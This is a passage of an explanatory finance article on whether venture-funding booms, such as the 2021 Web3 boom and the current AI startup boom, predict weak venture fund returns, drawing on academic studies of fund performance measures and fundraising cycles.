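# Does a venture-funding boom in AI startups predict weak returns? A comparison with the 2021 Web3 boom

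## How venture funds invest and how their returns are measured

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares, hoping that a few will grow very large. The amount invested varies sharply from year to year. In 2021 a good deal of it went into Web3, the name then used for internet services built on blockchains and crypto tokens. Since 2023 far more has gone into artificial intelligence (AI) startups. Many investors believe that funds that invest during such booms earn weak returns, and they cite Web3 as a warning about AI.

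The belief raises the questions of whether funds that invest in a boom earn less than funds that invest at other times, and whether AI funding is a boom of that kind. The answers depend on how a venture fund works, how and when its returns can be measured, and what people mean by "boom" and "weak returns", since they use both terms in several ways.

### Who promises the money and who spends it

A venture fund is a pool of money with a limited life. Most of the money comes from institutions such as pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and university endowments (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021, *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*). These investors, called limited partners, promise a sum when the fund starts but keep the cash until the firm that runs the fund, called the fund manager or general partner, requests it. The manager requests portions of the money, through capital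 calls, as it finds startups to invest in. It also takes a yearly fee and a share of the profits, and researchers normally report the investors' returns after subtracting both.

A venture fund usually lasts ten years. The manager buys shares in startups during the first few years and later tries to turn them into cash through an exit, either a sale of the company to a larger one or a stock exchange listing. Janeway and colleagues put successful exits at seven to ten years after the investment. A startup the fund invests in during year three may therefore still be private at the end of year ten, and in practice funds run longer than ten years. *How Do Private Equity Investments Perform Compared to Public Equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan, 2015) gives a typical legal life of 10 to 13 years for private equity funds, a class that includes venture funds, and a usual investment period of five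 or six years.

To compare funds, researchers group them by vintage, which Harris and colleagues define as the year of a fund's first capital call. This can be misleading because a 2021-vintage fund may have bought most of its shares in 2022, 2023 and 2024, at the prices of those years.

Fund investors have very little control over this timing. Brown, Harris and colleagues (2020) stress in *Can Investors Time Their Exposure to Private Equity?* that investors choose when to make a promise and how large to make it, and the manager decides the rest. The Californian public pension fund CalPERS, for example, promised $27 billion to private equity funds over 2007 and 2008 and only $2.2 billion over the next two years. CalPERS chose when and how much to promise, but the managers decided when to call the money and when to sell what they bought with it.

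### Why a few companies make most of the profit

A fund that buys shares in a startup can lose only what it paid, but its gain has no upper limit. Most startups return little or nothing. Suppose a manager puts $10 million into each of ten companies. Six fail completely, three return exactly what they cost, and the manager sells the tenth stake for 22 times its price. The fund collects $250 million on the $100 million it invested, which is a good result, but without the tenth company it would have collected $30 million.

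In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) tracked the careers and deals of individual US venture capitalists from 1996 to 2025 and estimated the net profit on each person's investments. The top 1%, about 120 people, accounted for about 57% of the roughly $1.2 trillion total, and the top 5% for about 90%. Only 38% of those who had made at least one investment had ever had a successful one.

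The same lopsidedness appears between whole funds. Harris and colleagues sorted North American venture funds of the 1994 to 2010 vintages into quarters by performance within each vintage. On their measure, in which 1 means the fund did exactly as well as the stock market, the top quarter averaged 3.29 and the bottom quarter 0.45. More recent funds already show a similar spread. For the 2019 vintage, Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026) gives a median fund worth 1.33 times the money paid in, against 3.01 times for a fund at the 90th percentile. (Carta is a company that administers venture funds, most of them small.)

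### One fund, four measures

Four measures are common in discussions of fund returns, and one hypothetical fund can illustrate them all. Investors pay $100 million into the fund on the first day. Ten years later, the fund pays out $250 million and closes. Over the same ten years, the stock market index doubles.

TVPI, short for total value to paid-in capital, is the cash paid out plus the estimated value of whatever the fund still holds, divided by the money paid in. This fund has no holdings left, so its TVPI is 250 divided by 100, or 2.5. Many studies call the same number the multiple, or MOIC.

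DPI, distributions to paid-in capital, counts only the cash. Here it is also 2.5, because for a closed fund the two measures always agree.

IRR, the internal rate of return, is the yearly rate at which the money paid in would have to grow to produce the payouts on the dates when they arrived. If investors pay in $100 and receive $250 ten years later, the IRR is about 9.6%, the rate r that solves 100 × (1 + r)¹⁰ = 250.

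PME, the public market equivalent, compares the fund with listed shares. It uses the return of a stock index to adjust every payment to a common date, then divides the payouts by the payments in. The $100 million would have grown to $200 million in the index after ten years, and the fund paid out $250 million, so its PME is 1.25, meaning that its investors ended up with 25% more than the index would have given them. *Private Equity Performance* (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005) developed the measure and found that the average private equity fund, after fees, roughly matched the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

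TVPI and DPI don't account for time, so a multiple of 2.5 looks the same whether it took five years or fifteen. IRR does account for time, but it can be very misleading when a fund, or a long-running programme of funds, has large payouts early on. CFA Institute's *The Tyranny of IRR* (2024) collects examples, including a 2016 magazine article which reported that Yale's endowment had earned 93% a year on venture capital since the programme began. At that rate, $1 million would grow to more than $500 billion in twenty years. Yale has nowhere near that much, because an IRR is the growth rate of the whole sum only if the investor can reinvest each payout at the same rate. The article also gives results for 12,306 private funds of all types taken together: an IRR of 12.4%, a TVPI of 1.52 and a PME of 1.05. Although the IRR looks high, the PME means that the funds finished only about 5% ahead of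 the S&P 500 over their whole lives.

A weakness of PME is that the result depends on the choice of index. Venture funds are riskier than a basket of large companies, so the S&P 500 may be too easy a benchmark. Harris and colleagues found that the choice made little difference to averages over long periods. The average North American venture fund in their data had a PME of 1.23 against the S&P 500 and 1.30 against an index of small growth companies. Benchmarks simulating an investor who borrows to hold one and a half times or twice as much of the S&P 500 gave 1.21 and 1.27.

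### The same fund in year five

If the invented fund has sold one small company and paid out $10 million by its halfway point, and the manager estimates that the remaining holdings are worth $150 million, its TVPI is (10 + 150) / 100, or 1.6, and its DPI is 0.1. Its IRR is 9.9%, calculated by the convention of treating the estimate as a final payout.

Of the $160 million used to calculate the year-five TVPI of 1.6, $150 million is the estimated value of holdings the fund has not sold. A fund with the same year-five report could finish with a TVPI of 2.5 if the holdings sell for $240 million, or 0.85, a loss for its investors, if they sell for $75 million.

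Researchers have long disagreed about how far to trust such estimates. A private company has no daily share price, so managers rely heavily on the price investors paid in its latest funding round. Some researchers have accused managers of overvaluing their holdings. Harris and colleagues think later evidence shows the opposite, with estimates on average a little below the cash that investors eventually received. They add that since the end of 2008 US accounting rules have required managers to revalue holdings every quarter. They also note that a fund's multiple has historically tended to rise as the fund ages, so an unimpressive TVPI in year three is normal.

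But even an honest estimate can change a great deal as startup prices change. The median IRR of the 2017 vintage fell from 16.8% at the end of 2021 to 12.0% three years later, according to Carta's *2024 VC Fund Performance*. Startup valuations then recovered. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026) shows that by early 2026, the median TVPI had been climbing for six quarters in every vintage from 2017 to 2024. Payouts to investors did not keep pace. Fewer than half of the 2019 and 2020 funds had paid out anything, and fewer than one in five of the 2017 and 2018 funds had reached a DPI of 1, the point at which fund investors have their money back.

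When new investors pay more for a startup, every older fund that holds its shares reports a higher TVPI, though it has sold nothing. Interim results therefore tend to look best during a boom, when prices are highest. For this reason, CFA Institute considers even three-year returns in private markets not meaningful. Funds of the 2021 vintage had a median TVPI of 1.12 in July 2026, according to *Fund Benchmarks* (2026) by AngelList, a platform for startup investing. AngelList had earlier said that the typical 2021 fund might lose money. That is still possible, because most of the 1.12 is an estimate even after five years.

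### Three things called a boom

People use "boom" for a rise in fundraising, investment or price. Fundraising is the money that fund investors promise to venture funds, and investment is the money that goes into startups. Price is what a buyer pays per share. It is usually expressed as the post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company implied by its latest round, including the new money. A $10 million round buys a fifth of the company at a post-money valuation of $50 million, and a tenth at $100 million.

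Fundraising, investment and startup valuations often rise together, but they need not. A manager can spend in 2026 what fund investors promised in 2023 (such unspent promises are called dry powder), and corporations and other buyers outside venture funds also invest in startups. In the current AI boom, investment and valuations are high, but fundraising has been uneven. Investors put $412.7 billion into US startups in the first half of 2026, 86% of it into AI, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), and median valuations stood above their 2021 highs at every company stage. NVCA (2026), the trade association of US venture investors, described record investment through September alongside a difficult market for emerging and midsize fund managers, with most new promises going to large, established firms.

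The difference matters for the claim about AI because the best-known studies linking booms to poor returns measure fundraising. Brown and colleagues, for instance, add up the money promised to funds of each vintage and divide it by the total value of the US stock market, so that years such as 1995 and 2005 can be compared. They call this an imperfect estimate of the capital available for deals. It also covers the whole industry, whereas Web3 and AI are single sectors. A general fund of the 2021 vintage may hold a crypto exchange, a drug developer and a payroll software company, so its returns only partly reflect Web3.

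### Three things called weak returns

"Weak" returns can mean that fund investors made little money or lost some, as shown by a low IRR or a TVPI near or below 1. The term can also mean that they would have done better in listed shares, as shown by a PME below 1. A fund can be weak by one measure and strong by the other. A fund that doubles its investors' money while the index triples has a PME of 0.67. A fund that returns $90 million on $100 million while the index halves has a PME of 1.8, even though its investors lost $10 million. Brown and colleagues found that high fundraising tends to precede low returns in both senses, with a larger effect on absolute returns than on returns relative to the stock market.

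The typical fund can also do badly while the average looks fine, which is normal in venture capital. Across their full sample of 1984 to 2010 vintages, Harris and colleagues found an average PME of 1.23 and a median of 0.87. More than half the funds did worse than the S&P 500, but a minority did well enough to pull the average above it.

The average return is the fair guide for a pension fund that can spread its money over many venture funds, good and bad alike. If the best managers turn it away, the median may be closer to what it will get. Harris and colleagues found that, for the 1994 to 2010 vintages, a portfolio spread evenly over all four performance quartiles had a PME of 1.46. Without the top quartile, the PME was 0.85. With half the normal share of top-quartile funds, it was 1.15.

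The evidence is mixed on whether some investors have better access to the best venture funds. Successful venture managers tend to keep succeeding, so investors can in principle identify them, and the managers can choose whose money to accept. But a study by Sensoy, Wang and Weisbach, cited by Harris and colleagues, found that after 1998 no type of institution, including endowments, was reliably better than the others at picking venture funds or getting into them.

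## Fundraising booms and the fund returns that followed

Most of the evidence that booms hurt fund investors comes from comparing how much money venture funds raised each year with the eventual returns of funds of that vintage. Funds from heavy fundraising years generally did worse than funds from light ones. It is less clear how much of this pattern comes from the late 1990s alone, when investors rushed into young internet companies, and whether investors could have recognized a boom year at the time.

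### A line through 27 vintages

The fullest comparison is by Brown and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2021. They used data from Burgiss, a company that keeps records for fund investors, on every payment into and out of 1,845 venture funds worldwide. The funds have vintages from 1987 to 2013, and the payments run to September 2016. The records come from the investors' own books, so fund managers have little influence over which results appear. The data also cover 1,826 buyout funds, which buy established companies.

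The researchers pooled all the venture funds of each vintage into one imaginary fund and calculated its IRR, multiple and PME. They then fitted a straight line to the 27 results to see how each measure changed with the money raised that year as a share of the US stock market's value.

| Measure of return | Level of the line at zero fundraising | Change for each extra unit of fundraising | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
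| IRR | 48.92% | −216.73 points | 0.24 |
| Multiple | 3.98 | −14.36 | 0.31 |
| PME | 2.04 | −5.87 | 0.21 |

All three slopes are negative and statistically significant. They are measured per full unit of fundraising, which is far more than venture funds have ever raised, so a step of 0.05 is easier to interpret. A rise of 0.05 lowers the predicted IRR by 10.8 percentage points (0.05 × 216.73), the predicted multiple by 0.72 and the predicted PME by 0.29. If the measure rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the predicted IRR falls from 27.2% to 16.4% and the predicted PME from 1.45 to 1.16. At about 0.18, the predicted PME falls to 1, which means the fund only matches listed shares.

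R² is the share of the variation between vintages that the line accounts for. Here it is between a fifth and a third, so more than two thirds of the variation comes from other factors.

Buyout funds show a weaker version of the same pattern. Harris and colleagues estimated that PME was 0.075 lower for buyout funds and 0.39 lower for venture funds in years in the top quarter for fundraising than in years in the bottom quarter. For venture funds, the IRR was also about 10 percentage points a year lower and the multiple was 0.83 lower. These venture effects were larger than those in their 2014 study, which used fewer funds and three fewer years of data.

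### What 0.05 means in money

To apply the line to a real year, a reader needs the unit of the fundraising measure, which Brown and colleagues don't state. The reader can work it out from the similar regression that Harris and colleagues ran on the 1993 to 2010 vintages.

Fundraising in the table above is almost certainly a percentage of US stock market value, because that unit brings the slopes close to those of Harris and colleagues. They added up the commitments made to venture funds in the vintage year and the year before, and divided the sum by the value of the US stock market. The result averaged 0.31%, or about 0.15% for a single year. Their PME slope is −2.98 for each percentage point of market value, so the slope for a single-year measure should be about twice as steep, or roughly −6. The slope in the table is −5.87. The slopes for multiples agree about as well (−12.7 against −14.36)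 and those for IRRs less closely (−155 against −217), but any other unit would make the two studies differ by a factor of about a hundred. A rise of 0.05 therefore means extra commitments worth 0.05% of the market, which is $5 billion when the market is worth $10 trillion.

Even with the right unit, the line in the table gives meaningless results if the fundraising total comes from a different source. Brown and colleagues counted the money raised by funds in the Burgiss database. Harris and colleagues used estimates for the whole US industry from *Private Equity Analyst*, a trade publication. On those estimates, two-year fundraising peaked at about 0.7% of market value for the 2000 and 2001 vintages, or about 0.35% a year. At 0.35, the line predicts a multiple of −1.05, which is impossible because a fund cannot return less than nothing. The 2000 vintage had a multiple of about 1. Putting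 a headline fundraising figure for 2021 or 2026 into this equation would also give a meaningless result.

### How much 27 observations can show

The slopes are imprecise. The PME estimate is 2.6 standard errors from zero, which implies a 95% range of about −1.2 to −10.5. In the example of a 0.05 rise, that range corresponds to a PME loss of between 0.06, which few investors would notice, and 0.53, which would turn a good vintage into a bad one.

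That range is also calculated as if the 27 vintages were independent observations, which they are not. Funds started in 1998 and 1999 buy shares in many of the same years and sell them in the same markets, so a good or bad stretch for exits affects several vintages at once. The year-by-year results of Harris and colleagues for North American funds, weighted by fund size, show only one large rise and one large fall over the whole period. The PME was above 1 for every vintage from 1987 to 1998, reaching 4.34 for 1996, then fell to 0.89 for 1999 and 0.78 for 2000. For the 2003 to 2010 vintages, it stayed between 0.95 and 1.23.

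The 2002 vintage in that series fits the theory badly. Fundraising collapsed after 2001, yet the 2002 vintage had a PME of 0.79, about the same as the 2000 vintage.

The result of another test by Brown and colleagues depends heavily on the peak of the boom. For each year, they compared venture fundraising, as a share of stock market value, with its average over all earlier years since 1980. They then split the 27 vintages into high and ordinary years, using four cut-offs for "high".

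| A year counts as high if fundraising exceeds | Number of high years | PME of high years | PME of all other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| the past average | 11 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| 1.5 times the past average | 5 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| 2 times the past average | 2 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| 2.5 times the past average | 2 | 0.77 | 1.57 |

Funds raised in years of merely above-average fundraising did slightly better than the rest. Funds from the five years above 1.5 times the average did somewhat worse, but their PME of 1.40 is still excellent. Only the two years above twice the average had bad returns. Those years are almost certainly 1999 and 2000, when venture funds raised the most. Since they are among the five, the other three must have done considerably better than 1.40.

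The evidence that fund investors' returns fall a little with each extra billion raised is weaker than the regression makes it appear. There is strong evidence that the most extreme fundraising preceded poor returns, but it comes from only one boom.

### Poor in cash, less poor against the stock market

Funds that start in a boom look worse in absolute terms than against listed shares, partly because venture funds and the stock market tend to rise and fall together. In an example from Kaplan and Schoar, a fund that doubled its money between March 1997 and March 2000 would have had a PME of 0.97, because the S&P 500 slightly more than doubled. In another, a fund that only returned its investors' money between March 2000 and March 2003 would have had a PME of 1.69, because the index fell by 41%.

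Robinson and Sensoy (2016), in *Cyclicality, performance measurement, and cash flow liquidity in private equity*, studied 837 buyout and venture funds from 1984 to 2010. When share prices were high, managers called more money from investors and also paid out more, and payouts responded more strongly than calls. Funds that started in hot markets did badly in absolute terms, but much less so relative to the stock market. In a 2011 draft, they reported that the cash flows and performance of venture funds followed the market much more closely than those of buyout funds.

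The comparison with public markets removes only part of the effect for venture. The PME slope in the 27-vintage regression is still negative and significant, whereas the slope for buyout funds is barely distinguishable from zero. For a pension fund that would otherwise have held shares, investing in a venture boom still has a cost, but a smaller one than the IRRs alone would lead it to expect.

### Could an investor have used the pattern?

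In 2015 Harris and two colleagues concluded that a contrarian strategy of promising more money when other investors promised less would have succeeded in the past. The three later tested the idea in a paper with Brown, and the results for venture capital were disappointing.

Brown and colleagues imagined an investor who promises venture funds an average of $100 a year, spread across every fund of the vintage in proportion to size. They then varied the yearly amount using rules that a real investor could have followed. Under the simplest rule, the investor compares this year's fundraising with the average of the previous three years. If it is 1.3 times the average, an investor who follows the crowd promises $130 and a contrarian promises $70, and neither ever promises more than $200. Other rules use fundraising relative to the size of the stock market, or dry powder instead of new fundraising.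 For comparison, the researchers added an investor with perfect foresight, who puts $200 into each vintage that will beat the median and nothing into the others, and one who gets every choice wrong.

| How the investor sets the yearly promise | PME | IRR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount every year | 1.54 | 29.1% | 2.52 |
| Perfect foresight | 1.84 | 33.8% | 3.49 |
| Every choice wrong | 0.99 | 9.3% | 1.56 |
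| Fundraising against its three-year average: follow the crowd | 1.62 | 31.2% | 2.54 |
| Fundraising against its three-year average: contrarian | 1.43 | 27.2% | 2.38 |
| Fundraising against the stock market: follow the crowd | 1.54 | 29.0% | 2.39 |
| Fundraising against the stock market: contrarian | 1.51 | 29.1% | 2.59 |
| Dry powder against its three-year average: follow the crowd | 1.52 | 28.6% | 2.42 |
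| Dry powder against its three-year average: contrarian | 1.55 | 29.5% | 2.62 |
| Dry powder against the value of funds' holdings: follow the crowd | 1.42 | 28.3% | 2.12 |
| Dry powder against the value of funds' holdings: contrarian | 1.61 | 29.4% | 2.94 |

An investor with perfect foresight would have earned a PME 0.30 higher than one who committed the same amount every year. No usable rule adds more than 0.08, and the rule that adds the most is to commit more when other investors do. A contrarian rule based on the three-year average of fundraising would have produced a PME of 1.43, lower than committing the same amount every year.

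Venture fundraising in 1997 and 1998 looked like a peak by every historical standard, so the contrarian cut back. Fundraising then rose far higher in 1999 and 2000. The 1997 and 1998 vintages did very well, with PMEs of 2.68 and 1.74 in the data of Harris and colleagues, because their managers could still sell companies while the boom lasted. Brown and colleagues found that the contrarian and the crowd-follower received similar payouts in most years, but the crowd-follower received far more cash in 1999 and 2000. After the crash, the three-year rule failed in the other direction. Fundraising fell below its recent average, so the contrarian committed more, and some of the extra money went into the weak 2002 vintage.

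The regression avoids these false alarms because it uses all 27 vintages, including the later ones that show fundraising had not peaked in 1997. An investor in 1997 could compare that year only with earlier ones.

The contrarian has the largest advantage under the rule that compares dry powder with the estimated value of everything active funds hold, with a PME of 1.61 against 1.42 and a multiple of 2.94 against 2.12. The rule makes some economic sense because it measures uninvested money relative to what managers have already invested. But the other three rules gave the contrarian a loss or almost no gain, all four depend on the same 27 years, and nobody in 1990 had a reason to pick this one. For buyout funds, the contrarian came out ahead under all four rules, by 0.06 to 0.11 of PME.

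Skipping boom years would not have helped much either. An investor who avoided the two vintages in which fundraising was more than twice its past average, and promised $100 in each of the other 25, would have had a PME of 1.57. That is 0.03 higher than investing every year, even though it avoids the worst venture boom on record. The gain is small because the mid-1990s funds earned enough to cover the losses on the two bad vintages.

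Fund investors as a group had lower returns than any of these, because they did not promise the same amount each year. An investor whose promises rose and fell in proportion to total fundraising would have had a PME of 1.20, finishing 20% ahead of the S&P 500, against 1.54 for equal yearly amounts. Following the crowd under the three-year rule gave a higher PME of 1.62 because that rule responds to growth and caps the yearly promise at $200, so it favoured the mid-1990s, when fundraising was growing fast from a low base. Promises in proportion to the total put the most money into 1999 and 2000. The gap of 0.34 between 1.54 and 1.20 is a fair estimate of what venture investors collectively lost through the timing of their promises.

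### Why a promise is a poor way to time the market

Part of the difficulty is that fund managers, not investors, decide when to buy and sell. To measure how much this matters, Brown and colleagues simulated funds that held only the S&P 500. One copied the dates on which real venture managers called money and paid it out, and its payouts had a correlation of 0.82 with those of real venture funds (1 would mean that they moved in perfect step). Other versions called money on the same dates but sold after a fixed three, five or seven years, and the correlation dropped to between 0.46 and 0.69. The managers' choice of when to sell explains much of the rise and fall in investors' cash, and the date when investors committed their money has little influence on it.

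An investor who keeps sitting out some years may also lose touch with venture managers, who raise a new fund every few years, or lose the staff who know how to judge them. The head of a pension fund's private equity team may hesitate to ask for a small budget in a hot year for fear that it won't be raised again later.

Luck in choosing funds can easily outweigh any gain from timing. Brown and colleagues simulated investors who picked funds at random and committed the same total each year. With seven venture funds per vintage, the standard deviation of the final PME was 0.14, nearly twice the largest gain from any timing rule. With one fund per vintage, it was 0.36. Only the largest institutions hold enough funds to expect returns close to the averages in the table.

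### New managers and established ones

The choice of manager mattered far more than the choice of year. Brown and colleagues call a manager experienced if it has raised at least two earlier funds of the same type. An investor who committed the same amount each year would have had a PME of 1.71 with only experienced venture managers and 1.15 with only newer ones. Funds larger than the median of their vintage had a PME of 1.61, and smaller ones 1.27. Investors can see a fund's size and its manager's experience when they commit, so these comparisons, unlike the regression, don't rely on hindsight. They do assume that the manager will accept the investor's money.

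Booms also affect new and established managers differently. Kaplan and Schoar used an older database, mostly of funds from the 1980s and 1990s. They found that more new managers entered the business, and raised more money, after years of high venture returns. For 754 venture funds, they then related each fund's five-year IRR to the number of funds started in the same year. When many funds started in the same year, returns were significantly lower for new managers and roughly unchanged for established ones. A five-year IRR still includes a lot of estimated value, so this is weaker evidence than final cash returns.

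Kaplan and Schoar also studied a larger sample of about 2,800 private equity funds, most of which had not disclosed their returns. They used a cruder measure of success, whether the manager ever raised another fund. When the S&P 500's return in the year before a fund started was ten percentage points higher, the manager was about four points less likely to raise another. A manager who raises money at the top of the market has to go back to investors in a slump, when even good managers struggle, so Kaplan and Schoar also controlled for the market's return three years later, when the manager would typically be raising its next fund. The estimate fell to about two and a half points but remained significant. When they measured boom conditions by the venture industry's returns instead of the stock market's, the results were ambiguous.

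These findings suggest that a boom lowers average returns partly by bringing in managers who do badly, and that investors who stay with established managers may avoid much of the decline. The industry's trade association has reported that most new commitments in the current boom are going to large, established firms. It is uncertain whether this protects their investors, because these firms are now receiving the kind of money that went to newcomers in the 1990s, and some of their funds have become very large.

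### Later vintages and interest rates

The newest vintage that Brown and colleagues cover is 2013, and most of its value was still an estimate when their data ended in September 2016. The same was true of other recent vintages. Harris and colleagues' data end in June 2014, when the median 2006 venture fund had realised only about a quarter of its value and the median 2010 fund about a tenth. The evidence from finished funds therefore comes mostly from vintages before the mid-2000s.

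No academic study appears to have rerun the regression with later vintages. The 2014 to 2016 vintages are now old enough for a useful test, but they came before the fundraising surge that investors most want to learn about. The 2020 to 2022 vintages will not have final results until the 2030s.

Some newer evidence concerns interest rates rather than fundraising. *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports a finding by PitchBook, which collects data on private markets, that venture funds have tended not to do well in periods of high interest rates. The US Federal Reserve has raised rates once in 2026 and may do so again in December. PitchBook analyst Emily Zheng expects current vintages to end up worth less than their present valuations imply. Garfinkle adds that nobody can prove that high rates caused the weak results.

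Older data only partly support this idea. Interest rates were very high in the mid-1980s, and in Harris and colleagues' data the vintages of 1984 to 1986 had PMEs between 0.67 and 0.78, among the worst on record. But the Federal Reserve's main rate was also above 5% throughout 1995 and 1996, and those vintages had PMEs of 3.14 and 4.34, among the best on record. The rate was close to zero in 2009 and 2010, and those vintages had PMEs of 1.05 and 1.13.

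## How a boom can lower returns

Venture funding lowers returns only if it grows faster than the number of startups worth funding. Gompers and Lerner (2003), in *Short-Term America Revisited*, explain this with supply and demand. When a new technology arrives, many more startups deserve money, but the supply of venture capital takes years to catch up, so existing funds can earn unusually high returns. When the supply does catch up, it often overshoots, and returns fall. In the mid-1990s, returns rose despite rapid growth in fundraising, contrary to what many people in the industry expected, because the World Wide Web had created more good investments than existing funds could finance.

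When a boom brings in too much money, a fund may pay too much for its shares, buy into riskier companies, or find that nobody will finance those companies later. It may also have to sell in a slump, or its manager may become less careful. Researchers have measured fairly well how booms affect prices and the kinds of companies funded, but much of what people say about careless managers is opinion.

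### Paying more for the same company

Suppose a fund invests $4 million in a startup. Later funding rounds halve the fund's stake, and the company then sells for $500 million. The fund's return depends on the post-money valuation at which it invested.

| | Bought at $20 million | Bought at $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stake at purchase | 20% | 6.7% |
| Stake after later rounds | 10% | 3.3% |
| Fund's share of the $500 million | $50 million | $16.7 million |
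| Multiple on this investment | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Multiple on ten such investments if the other nine fail | 1.25 | 0.42 |

The company is equally successful in both columns. At the lower price the fund makes a 25% profit before fees, and at the higher price it loses more than half its money. The fund would need the one successful company to sell for $1.2 billion to break even at the higher price.

It is harder to establish that money flowing into venture funds pushes startup prices up, because investors also put in more money when startups have better prospects, which justify higher prices. In *Money chasing deals*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) addressed this by using buyout fundraising as an instrument, meaning a variable that is correlated with venture fundraising but not with the quality of startups. Pension funds and endowments tend to decide how much to put into private equity as a whole,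 so buyout and venture funds often receive more money at the same time. But buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with startups' prospects. If startup prices rise along with the part of venture fundraising that buyout fundraising predicts, the extra money is the likely cause.

Startup valuations rose as investors promised more money to venture funds, and the result held when Gompers and Lerner controlled for the startups' characteristics and for stock market valuations. The second control matters because a strong stock market could both encourage pension funds to back buyout funds and improve startups' prospects. The data covered more than 4,000 ventures from 1987 to 1995, and Janeway and colleagues put the effect at a 7% to 20% increase in valuations for each doubling of the money promised. The effect was largest in the states with the most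 venture activity, where more funds compete for the same deals.

Gompers and Lerner also found that changes in valuations appeared unrelated to whether the companies eventually succeeded. If valuations had risen because startups were getting better, companies funded at higher valuations should have succeeded more often. They concluded that funds were probably competing for a limited number of attractive investments.

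Each doubling of fundraising raises prices by an estimated 7% to 20%. Even at 20%, fundraising would have to grow more than sixtyfold to triple prices, as in the table. An eightfold rise, which is three doublings, would increase prices by 23% to 73% and reduce a fund's multiple from 2.5 to between 1.4 and 2.0. The 2000 vintage ended up with a multiple of about 1, so these estimates suggest that higher entry prices account for only part of its poor result. However, the estimates come from years before the internet boom, and prices may respond more strongly when fundraising is extreme.

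### Riskier companies or worse ones

A boom also changes which startups get money. More of a fund's companies will fail if it lowers its standards or if it takes bigger risks on unproven ideas. The successful ones will be worth less in the first case and more in the second, so the failure rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, examined how 12,285 US startups that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2004 had fared by the end of 2010. They compared startups first funded in quarters when many others were also getting their first money with startups first funded in quiet quarters.

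| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first investment | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| *Startups that listed:* | | |
| Money raised before listing | $51 million | $32 million |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
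| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The failures are confirmed bankruptcies. If companies that had raised no funding for more than five years also count as failures, the failure rate for the whole sample rises from 27% to 55%.

The difference in failure rates remained after the researchers controlled for industry, period, location, the startup's age and the size of its first round. A startup funded in a quarter at the 75th percentile of activity had a 35% chance of failing, compared with 20% at the 25th percentile. When the researchers excluded startups funded during the internet boom, from 1998 to 2000, the estimated effect of the same increase in activity on failure was less than half as large, though still statistically significant.

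The difference in value could reflect timing, since many startups from busy quarters may have listed when share prices were high. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore compared companies that listed in the same year. The difference shrank but did not disappear. Companies from quarters at the 75th percentile of activity were worth an estimated $54 million more at listing than those from quarters at the 25th percentile, and this estimate changed little when they excluded startups from 1998 to 2000.

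Busy quarters might also attract different investors, with skilled ones finding the big successes and newcomers backing the failures. The researchers therefore compared each investor's choices in busy quarters with the same investor's choices in quiet ones. The effect on failure was almost unchanged and the effect on value was somewhat smaller, so the same investors were changing what they bought. Failure rates rose by similar amounts for inexperienced investors and experienced ones, defined as those with at least five investments in the previous two years. Only the experienced investors had clearly larger successes in busy periods. This fits Kaplan and Schoar's finding that when many funds started at once, returns fell for new managers but not for established ones.

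### Did the money itself change the choices?

New technologies are risky and attract money, so startups might look riskier in booms even if investors behaved no differently. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this with the same kind of instrument as Gompers and Lerner. They used the money buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier, since venture managers take one to three years to invest what they raise.

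The estimated effect on failure was slightly larger than in the ordinary comparison, and the effect on value at listing more than doubled. A 10% increase in the number of startups funded raised that value by about 4.6% instead of 2.1%. This is fairly good evidence that plentiful money makes funds choose riskier startups, but it depends on the assumption that buyout fundraising does not predict how risky new startups will be two years later. In a summary of an earlier draft, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf reported similar results with a different instrument, a strong market for stock listings two to three years before.

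The study has no figures for the prices investors paid, so it does not show what they earned. The table allows a rough estimate of what the startups were worth. Multiplying the share that listed by the average value at listing gives $38 million per startup funded in a busy quarter and $26 million per startup funded in a quiet one, but most of that difference comes from the year of listing. If listed companies from busy quarters had been worth only $54 million more than the others, the first figure would have been about $25 million, no better than in quiet quarters. Listed companies from busy quarters also raised 59% more money before listing, which usually means that early investors gave up more of their stake. Given the higher entry prices that Gompers and Lerner measured, the average return on startups funded in busy quarters was probably lower.

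### Why the median can fall when the average rises

More risk can raise or lower the average return, but it tends to lower the typical fund's return. In an exaggerated example, every fund holds ten startups, and each startup either fails or succeeds.

In a quiet market, one startup in five succeeds and returns ten times the money. The average multiple is 2.0. The median fund has two successes and also returns twice its money, and about 11% of funds have no successes.

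In a boom, only one startup in twenty succeeds. The average multiple rises to 2.5 if each success returns 50 times the money, but falls to 1.5 if each returns 30 times. Either way, about 60% of funds have no successes, so the median fund loses everything.

The real differences are much smaller. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, 13% of startups funded in quiet quarters listed on the stock market, compared with 10% of those funded in busy ones. If each startup independently had the average chance of listing for its period, 6% of funds with twenty startups would have no listings in a quiet period, compared with 12% in a busy one.

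### Raising money again after the boom

A startup that doesn't yet cover its costs depends on later investors, even if its business is going well. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) use the term "financing risk" for the danger that those investors won't invest. An example from their model, restated here in millions, shows how much this can cost an early investor.

A startup needs $1 million for an attempt that has a 50% chance of producing a company worth $4 million. If the attempt is inconclusive, the startup can spend another $1 million on a second attempt with the same odds. Investors who expect the second round to be available will value the startup at $1.5 million before the first investment, so the first $1 million buys 40%. The second round, if needed, halves that stake to 20%.

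The first investor's expected payout is $0.8 million from success at the first attempt (50% × 40% × $4 million) plus $0.2 million from success at the second (25% × 20% × $4 million). The total equals the $1 million invested.

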